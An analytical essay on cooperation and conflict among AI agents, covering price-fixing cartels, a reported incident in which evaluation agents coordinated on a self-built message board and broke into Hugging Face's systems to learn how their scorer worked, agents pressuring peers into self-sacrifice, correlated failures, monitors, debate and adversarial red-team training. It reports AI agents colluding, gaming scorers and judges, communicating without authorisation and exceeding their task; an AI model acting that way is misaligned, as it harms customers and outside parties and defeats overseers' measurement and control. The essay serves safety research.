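In deals between two agents, those who accept a rule can protect themselves from those who don't. Suppose a share s of agents sign the contract, cooperate with each other and defect against everybody else. If mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, a signer averages 2s + (1 − s), or 1 + s, while an outsider gets 1. Joining is therefore attractive even when few others have joined, provided signers can recognise each other.

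Cooperation is harder to sustain over shared resources, because the signers of a contract can't exclude outsiders from the benefits. In the three-player public goods game, if two agents sign and contribute while the third stays out, the outsider gets 2 points and the signers get 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed. If all three contribute, each gets 1.5, so the outsider does better by staying out. One remedy, used in CoopEval, is a contract that binds nobody until everybody has signed. An agent that refuses to sign then gets 1 point instead of 1.5. Crowdfunding similarly collects pledges only if they reach a target. But if a contract needs the signatures of thousands of agents, any one of them can block it.

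Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint can protect a shared resource, because competitors will quickly take whatever a restrained organisation leaves. They prefer quotas, prices or automatic limits that the operator of the shared system imposes on every participant. They also cite Elinor Ostrom's work on commons that survived under monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions.

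Whether anybody can impose such rules depends on where the agents interact. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents inside one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. Inside one organisation, the owner can require contracts or a mediator and remove agents that refuse. A marketplace can do much the same if its participants accept its authority and it doesn't abuse that authority. Reid and colleagues consider identity registries and reputation systems for the open internet largely immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

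Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat any unknown agent on the open internet as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. An agent's disposition matters most there, because it must decide for itself whether to honour a deal. Claude agents cooperated without an enforcer when they negotiated truces over a shared backend, but they were copies of one model and could not leave and take a new name.

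## When does cooperation between AI agents harm people?

Contracts, mediators and repeated dealings can help AI agents reach an outcome that is better for all of them. That outcome can still be bad for people, because the payoffs count only what the agents get.

Suppose several shops, each run by an agent, sell the same item, which costs them 10. Sixty customers would pay up to 16 for it, and forty would pay up to 12. If competition keeps the price at 10, the shops make no profit and the customers gain 440 (60 × 6 + 40 × 2). If the shops agree to charge 16, only the first sixty customers buy. The shops earn 360 and the customers gain nothing. Every shop is better off, but the customers lose 80 more than the shops gain, because forty sales no longer happen.

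Agents that care about each other are more likely to do this. In the first section, w was the weight an agent gives to the other players' payoffs, and a high w solved the prisoner's dilemma. Here, an agent with w = 1 counts the whole 360 as a gain. It will object to the agreement only if it also counts customers' losses at more than 82 per cent of their value (360/440).

Cooperation between agents can also harm the people or companies they work for. A company might have one agent write code and another review it, so that the code gets an independent check. If the two agents agree to approve everything, both finish sooner, but the company gets no real check.

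### How many sellers can keep a price up?

Every member of a cartel can gain by undercutting the rest, so the agreement lasts only if members have enough to lose later. Suppose n equal sellers share a profit of Π in each round, and the market continues after each round with probability δ. A seller that sticks to the agreed price expects Π/n per round, or Π/(n(1 − δ)) in total. A seller that goes slightly lower takes almost the whole Π once. If the others then cut their prices to cost for good, it earns nothing afterwards. Sticking to the price is at least as good if

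Π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight, so the market has to last at least as many rounds, on average, as it has sellers.

This is one reason to expect less collusion in crowded markets, but agents that set prices more often weaken this protection. Suppose a market has a 50% chance of surviving each day, perhaps because a new product may replace the old one. If sellers set prices once a day, δ is 1/2 and a cartel can have at most two members. If agents set prices every hour, δ is 0.5^(1/24), or about 0.97, and a cartel can have up to 35 members.

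The calculation assumes that rivals notice a price cut at once. If they take k rounds to notice, the undercutter keeps the whole market for k rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With a delay of five rounds, three sellers need a δ of at least 0.92 instead of 0.67. So a public price list, which helps customers find the cheapest offer, also helps a cartel catch members that cheat.

### From learning programs to language models

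The condition shows when a cartel can last, but not whether sellers will form one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing programs would collude, using Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. The programs consistently learnt to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They kept prices up by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation, whereas the calculation above assumes a permanent price war. The result held when the researchers varied the number of sellers, gave them different costs or added uncertainty.

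A program of this kind has to learn to collude by operating in the market, whereas a language model has already read about price wars. Even so, early research on language models had mixed results. Yao and colleagues cite studies in which agents' prices ended up above the competitive level and others in which the models' choices looked more random than strategic.

Yao and colleagues also tested a game in which collusion hurts a seller. Two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each gets a share in proportion to its bid. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that if all bidders lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. In one run, the agents soon cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2. By the paper's payoff formula, this raised their combined profit from 1 to 1.7 and lowered the network operator's income from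 1 to 0.3. Yao and colleagues describe the point where such runs settle as maximising social welfare, but they count only the bidders' payoffs. With the operator included, the total is 2 before and after, so the bidders' whole gain came from the operator. Because the prompt came close to instructing the agents to collude, the experiment is better evidence that models can carry out a collusive plan than that they will think of one.

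In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where each could buy stock at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by using a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

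Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because competition also pushes sellers towards a single price, the wholesale cost. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but reports neither the prices nor the profits, so we can't tell how much customers would have overpaid. The agents may have matched prices to avoid retaliation, as in the cartel condition, or they may have been similar enough to pick the same high price independently. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by forcing one agent to cut its price for a round. Sellers that rely on retaliation should cut their prices in response and later return to the old price, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

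A regulatory ban on private channels between agents would stop explicit agreements on minimum prices, but agents could still match each other's prices through public listings. Hiding the listings from sellers would slow retaliation against price cuts, though agents that think alike could coordinate without seeing them. Aligning each agent better with its shop's owner wouldn't help customers either, because the owners profit from the cartel.

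### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

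The first post on the main message board was a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Most of them were probably stuck too, since 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

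The agents soon found a shortcut to the hidden text. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In fact, the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

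The agents had little reason to compete. OpenAI scored each one separately, so one agent's success didn't hurt the others, and a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped them all. Because their interests were almost fully shared, they needed no contract or threat of retaliation to keep working together. But their interests conflicted with those of OpenAI, which wanted an honest measurement, and of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

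Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned in their reasoning whether it was ethical, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents on the board at the time joined in. We shouldn't apply that percentage to OpenAI's agents in general, because most of them never reached the board, and those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so.

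Anderson cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 did something similar, using public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. In another of his examples, the agents may not have known they were doing harm. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. An agent that refuses every request it recognises as harmful can still contribute to such a campaign, because it sees only one piece.

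### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some of the OpenAI agents ran what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments. An agent would try something that might end its run or ruin its task so that the others could learn from what happened. One coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

The recruiters sometimes pressed hard. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own result was already worthless and that the information would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that the step was irreversible and that it was reluctant to waste its remaining budget, but it cited fairness and apparently went ahead. A different agent gave in to similar pressure although it had a very large budget left.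 In an earlier case, an agent tried a risky experiment at another's request and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

Not every agent was willing to risk its own result. The agent that first proposed a way to get information about the scorer planned an ambitious version for the end of its own run. It estimated that this version had a more than 10 per cent chance of spoiling its result, and removed it minutes before submitting.

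The argument about known last rounds implies that a selfish agent has no reason to help anyone after its last move. These agents did help, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. But many believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the hidden text too early, so they thought they were giving up very little. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of success left, and that an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. The others gain 0.3 successes on average, so the agent should volunteer if w, the weight it gives another agent's success relative to its own, is above 1/6 (0.05/0.3). In a large enough group, even slight concern for others can justify giving up one's own task.

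i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) summarises three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, about why agents did this. Training to be agreeable may make models give in to repeated requests. Models may have absorbed ideas of solidarity and sacrifice from human writing. Finally, training may have rewarded groups for reaching a shared goal, which fits OpenAI's view that learning to work under other agents contributed to the deference. The first hypothesis fits the agents that gave in to pressure better than it fits those that volunteered and described their actions as altruistic. An experimenter could test it by making the same request once, without pressure, and counting how many agents still agree.

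Altruism was probably not the main motive for the attack. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as seeking to help their peers or the group (an agent could have several motives). The researchers didn't check these classifications in detail.

Developers who hope to make agents safe by making them kind to each other have more reason to worry about the experiments in which agents put themselves at risk than about the cartels. The agents that colluded on prices were pursuing profit, as instructed. But some of the OpenAI agents set aside the tasks they had been told to finish, for the sake of a group that no human had authorised.

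### When copies make the same mistake

The sacrifices also depended on a mistaken belief that hundreds of agents shared about the scorer. An agent that thought its result was worthless could have got full marks by submitting the answer it already had. The mistaken belief came from a paper describing the test, and when the agents talked to each other, they spread it instead of correcting it.

Copies of a model can also make the same choice without communicating. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have told each other about them.

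Suppose 20 agents each have a 5 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. On average, one of them makes it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least half make it is about one in 90 million. If the agents are exact copies in the same situation, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 make it. Testing a single agent gives the same 5 per cent in both cases, so ordinary tests can't reveal the difference. A company that could cope with one faulty agent a day might not cope with 20 at once.

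Anthropic saw such a collapse when it had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. This is a social dilemma, because an agent that asks more often than the others may get served sooner, but the agents' similarity made it worse. Some people would probably have given up or tried later, whereas these agents all chose the same tactic and none backed off.

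Groups of agents can also agree too readily. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In cases like these, adding agents that agree with each other makes a wrong decision look better supported than it is.

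The danger is greatest when a model supervises copies of itself, because whatever misleads the worker may also mislead the supervisor. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors be different models, preferably from a different family. He expects failures to spread either when agents persuade each other or when they all come across the same misleading material, such as a file in a shared codebase. He adds that a study of spread through persuasion found it easy to prevent at present.

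Wijk and colleagues faced this problem in their own investigation. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They spot-checked what they could, but for a number of episodes they had to rely on the model's summaries without reading the transcripts closely enough to verify them. The accounts of sacrifice above may therefore be somewhat too flattering to the agents.

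Using different models makes identical mistakes less likely but doesn't guarantee independence. GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal model behind most of the attack worked together on the same board.

### Why the remedies pull against each other

Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on rules might prevent failures like the flooded job queue. That seems sensible for a queue, but a private channel allowed Anthropic's sellers to agree on minimum prices by the third round, and OpenAI's agents built a forum for themselves.

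Anderson argues in his post for the Cooperative AI Foundation that this kind of tradeoff is general. Developers want to avoid miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but a measure against one can make another worse. Agents trained to work together may defer to a group with bad aims. Training them to stick to their own tasks may prevent that, but could also make them fight over a shared server or resist correction. The table applies his argument to measures discussed so far.

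| Measure | Problem it reduces | Problem it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| A channel between agents | Flooded queues | Agreed prices |
| More concern for other agents | Sabotage | Cartels, sacrifices for an unauthorised group |
| More commitment to one's own task | Joining an unauthorised group | Fights over shared resources |
| Agents running on different models | Identical mistakes | Failure to agree on anything |
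| Hiding agents' actions from each other | Retaliation that protects a cartel | Cheating, because nobody can see it |

I think the argument is right about measures that affect all cooperation alike. If a developer can adjust only w, no setting suits both the queue and the shops, because giving way to each other helps agents in the queue but harms the shops' customers. But a developer might be able to adjust more than w. An agent that gives full weight to everyone its actions affect would stop flooding the queue. It would also refuse to join the cartel, because the customers would lose 440 and the shops would gain only 360.

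This would not entirely remove the conflict. A company wants its sales agent to get a good price, not to value customers' money as much as the company's. And an agent can notice that it is harming outsiders and carry on, as many of the OpenAI agents did. Developers could pursue a less demanding aim, which is for agents to cooperate freely but only where their principals and the rules allow it. If developers could achieve this reliably, most of the conflicts in the table would disappear, because agents that set up a forum to manage a job queue would no longer go on to set one up to fix prices.

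### Can agents cooperate only where they have permission?

OpenAI's experience suggests that it is difficult to limit cooperation between agents to tasks where it is allowed. It trained its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official tool on tasks that permitted this. OpenAI believes the habit then spread to tasks without the tool, where agents began leaving each other notes in places that several of them could reach. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

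However, this was not a fair test of whether models can learn limits. OpenAI says the training reinforced the improvised communication, presumably because it sometimes helped agents get a higher score. OpenAI didn't yet know about this communication, so it wasn't trying to discourage it. A proper test would reward communication through the official tool and penalise it everywhere else.

There are signs that models can respect some limits. A few agents that found the board refused to take part, one because it considered the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections. It dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But both agents were taking part in the attack at the time, so they respected only a minor limit.

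OpenAI's tests after the incident provide stronger evidence. When it ran its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, their tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and does not cover communication between agents. Even if it also applies to communication, a large group would still be at some risk. Suppose the chance that an agent starts an unauthorised board falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. In a group of 20,000, an average of two agents would start one, instead of 200, and the chance of at least one doing so would be 86 per cent. The group would be much safer only if the other agents also became less willing to join.

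An agent also has to know whose permission counts. In one case, an agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. By the end of the attack, the agents had developed a way to sign their messages, but a signature could only show which agent had sent a message, not whether a human had approved it. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it plans to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible. It has not yet published results.

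A developer could check whether such training works by testing one model, with its weights fixed, in several situations. In one, agents would have to agree how to share a job queue. In another, they would be competing sellers with a chance to fix prices. In a third, an agent working alone would come across messages from others. A model that always cooperates would do well only in the first situation, and a model that never cooperates would fail it. Developers seldom run tests like these. Anderson notes that safety reports for new models contain almost no tests of several agents together, apart from Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. The Arena runs in which GPT-5.5 stayed out of price-fixing didn't show whether it cooperates readily when it should.

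Until tests like these exist, developers have to rely partly on limits outside the agents. OpenAI has started to isolate its agents more strictly from each other and the internet, and now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, because the agents wrote openly about their plans and seldom about hiding them from people. But the monitors may catch less if developers also use their findings to penalise models in training, which would create the pressure to hide that Anderson describes. Developers can also limit agents by giving them opposed interests, as in a debate where each gains by exposing the other's errors.

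## Can zero-sum incentives make AI systems safer?

The sellers' cartel and the OpenAI agents' message board both depended on a shared gain. A zero-sum game has no shared gain, so the agents have nothing to collude over. Repeating the game doesn't change this, because threats of retaliation can sustain collusion only when both agents gain from it. A developer who trusts neither of two models could therefore set them against each other by rewarding each for exposing the other's mistakes.

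Rivalry between AI systems makes people safer only if the systems win by doing something people want, such as pointing out a real error. When agents fight over a server, for example, nobody benefits.

### How debate is meant to work

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game of this kind for questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that said the most true and useful things. Each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. After training, the developer can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

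Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess this last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places. The agents aren't assigned sides, and both may give the same answer.

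The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose two equally skilled debaters each win half the time when both are honest. If an honest opponent can get a lie rejected with probability f, a liar wins with probability 1 − f, so lying improves a debater's chances only if f is below 1/2. The value of f depends on the judge as well as the opponent.

In theory, debate can settle questions far beyond what the judge could check alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million. If Bob disagrees, Alice must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where he thinks the count is wrong. After about 20 such steps, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem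 in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the question. Without debate, a judge who only checks proposed solutions can settle the problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. A program acting as judge saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9 per cent of the time. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the figure fell to 74.4 per cent. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel showed, which makes the test much easier than a debate in words.

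### Does debate help weaker judges?

The best evidence on the zero-sum reward itself comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Reward hacking here means raising the score by exploiting the judge's errors. In the baseline, the solver, Alice, earned reward r for convincing the judge that its answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, Bob, which attacked Alice's solution and earned 1 − r. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

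Without a critic, Alice learnt to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed near the peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

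But Bob had a reason to fool the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, Bob learnt to nitpick, because it gained only when Alice lost. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, though Alice also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think that, without limits on the players, debate training will by default produce models that hack the judge. A zero-sum reward removes the motive to collude but, like the business training in the Vending-Bench episode, it can teach a model to mislead.

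Most other experiments use debaters that haven't been trained to debate. They measure whether a second opinion helps a judge, not whether rivalry makes models honest. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic agree or disagree with a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem. Both models could win, so the game wasn't zero-sum. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For three of five pairings of models, the score was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when the judge heard only the stronger model. Debate had no effect for the other two.

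Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only five pairings. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

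Human judges also seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is only modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy didn't improve when a single copy argued for one answer. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3 per cent.

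The same study found mixed results for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79, although the fall could be due to chance. Both judges were already right most of the time, so debate had more chances to turn a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

Cooperation between the two models may work better than rivalry for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for stronger ones. A weak judge may find an agreed line of reasoning easier to follow than two sophisticated opponents. However, two colluding models would also present an agreed line of reasoning, so the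 result is reassuring only where the models have no reason to deceive the judge.

### What if nobody can find the flaw?

A dishonest debater could hide its error in an argument too long to check. Suppose one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false and the opponent has time to examine 50. The opponent will find the flaw only 5 per cent of the time, even if it is sure the conclusion is wrong. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either, so reading its private reasoning might not help.

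Irving and colleagues already worried about proofs thousands of pages long. They suggested requiring a critic to name the first mistake, so that it can't keep moving from one accusation to the next. This stops a critic from wasting the judge's time, but it doesn't help an honest critic that can't find the mistake.

Later theoretical work tries to reduce the computation an honest debater needs to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even if its computation is limited and its opponent's is not. That guarantee covers only questions for which such a protocol exists, and many questions that depend on informal judgement may not have one.

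*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses the buried flaw more directly. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. In the example, the estimator can't find the false step, but it can rate each of the 1,000 steps 99.9 per cent likely. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 37 per cent chance of being sound (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To win, the prover would have to show that some estimate is too low, but neither debater can identify one that is.

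But an honest prover with 1,000 true steps could get the same 37 per cent. To do better, it would have to prove that steps rated at 99.9 per cent deserve 100. The method therefore needs arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences, and long chains of reasoning often do. Under the paper's definition, a protocol succeeds only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. This standard is demanding, but it concerns the outcomes perfect players would reach, and training may stop well short of them.

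### Training a model against an attacker

Developers can use the same kind of rivalry to make a model harder to misuse. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a request to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten version and responds to it. The attacker gains if the response is harmful or if the defender refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses the same amount. Including harmless requests prevents the defender from winning by refusing everything.

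Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt, including those nobody has tried. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender must then average at least zero in equilibrium, since otherwise it would do better to refuse everything. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would always use that prompt and push the average below zero, so no such prompt can exist.

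"Safe" here means only that the scoring model rates the response at zero or above, and training may never reach an equilibrium. The actual training also rewards correct formatting and, for the attacker, preserving the request's intent, so it isn't purely zero-sum. Still, Liu and colleagues report that this training cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95 per cent on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It also produced attacks 17.8 per cent more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which came to rely on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns.

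### Why some researchers drop the zero-sum reward

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains from anything that is bad for the defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) argues that this makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender then gets little practice against realistic attacks.

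The AdvGame method gives the attacker its own goal. The attacker is rewarded when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, which makes gibberish bad for both sides. Its developers also train separate models for the two roles, because they consider a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to be unsafe itself.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B in three of their tests.

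| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam (zero-sum) | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, version closest to Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Main version, attacker doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Main version, no averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

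AdvGame clearly did better than Self-RedTeam, but the separate rewards probably account for only part of the improvement. None of the comparisons between them changes only the rewards. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam differs mainly in its rewards and its use of two models, and it was much better in only one test. The main version also uses a judge that compares two responses instead of scoring one, and it generates its training examples from weights averaged over recent steps. Without the averaging, the main version did worse than Self-RedTeam in two of the three tests.

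The table also gives a rough idea of what active rivalry adds. An attacker that kept improving made hardly any difference on HarmBench but halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. Some of the safety came from refusing too much, at least for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. This model complied with 98.8 per cent of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in WildJailbreak before training, 69.9 per cent after AdvGame training and 72.8 per cent after Self-RedTeam training.

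Dropping the zero-sum reward also weakens the guarantee. An attacker with its own goal may have no reason to use some prompts that would produce harmful answers, so the defender can remain vulnerable to them at an ordinary equilibrium. *MAGIC* (2026), which also gives the two sides separate rewards, uses a stricter standard called subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as it can to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never choose.

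### How little it takes to buy silence

An attacker and a defender that both avoid gibberish share a small, harmless interest, but other shared interests could undermine the rivalry. Suppose two debaters each know of a flaw in the other's argument. A debater that exposes the flaw gains 1 point, and the other loses 1. If both stay silent, each gains s from something outside the game.

| | B stays silent | B exposes A's flaw |
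|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | s, s | −1, 1 |
| A exposes B's flaw | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is zero-sum when s = 0. In a single round, a debater whose opponent stays silent gets 1 for exposing the flaw and s for staying silent too, so exposing it is better unless s is at least 1.

Now suppose the same two debaters meet again with probability δ after each round, and that one exposure ends the silence for good. Staying silent is worth s/(1 − δ) in total. Exposing the flaw is worth 1 now and nothing afterwards. Silence therefore pays if

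s/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or s ≥ 1 − δ.

Irving and colleagues point out that remembering past debates doesn't change the best strategy when every debate is zero-sum. That is true when the debaters have no shared interest (s = 0), but if they meet often enough, even a tiny shared interest makes the best strategy depend on past debates. At δ = 0.9, a shared interest of 0.1 is enough, and at δ = 0.99, 0.01 is enough.

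Similarity between the debaters has the same effect as repetition. Suppose that when one debater exposes the flaw, the other does so at the same moment with probability b. A debater that accounts for this expects 1 − b from exposing the flaw, so silence is at least as good once s reaches 1 − b, even in a single round. Concern for the other debater also lowers the threshold. If each weights the other's points by w = 1/2, exposing a silent opponent is worth 1 − 1/2 and joint silence is worth 1.5s, so an s of 1/3 is enough.

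The shared interest could arise in several ways. Irving and colleagues mention that a debater might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. They also warn against rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. More speculatively, training itself could create a shared interest. If both debaters run on the same weights and would rather keep their present goals, they both lose when an exposed flaw leads the developer to retrain the model.

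A developer can respond by raising the reward for exposing a flaw. If exposure earns 10 points instead of 1, the shared interest at δ = 0.9 has to reach 1 instead of 0.1. But a larger reward also strengthens the incentive to make false accusations, which the critic in DeepMind's experiment made without it. It may be safer to reduce δ by starting each debate with fresh copies that can't remember earlier debates or leave messages for later ones.

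### Can diversity prevent collusion?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can make collusion difficult even for systems far more capable than people, an argument he adapts in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. Developers can make it harder by using many different systems, giving them opposed tasks, limiting their communication and making decisions one-off, especially if a single defector can ruin the plan. Drexler adds that developers also have practical reasons to do this. For instance, different systems propose better solutions, and different critics catch more errors. If he is right, people could get reliable answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them.

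In the example, one-off decisions lower δ, different designs lower b, and opposed tasks lower s. Adding critics also helps, but only if they choose independently. If each of ten independent critics has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a deception, the chance that all ten stay silent is about 11 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if they are exact copies that all make the same choice.

Shared training could therefore make the plan fail. Giving ten copies of one model different job titles doesn't make their choices independent. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same text, so their choices may be more correlated than their separate origins suggest.

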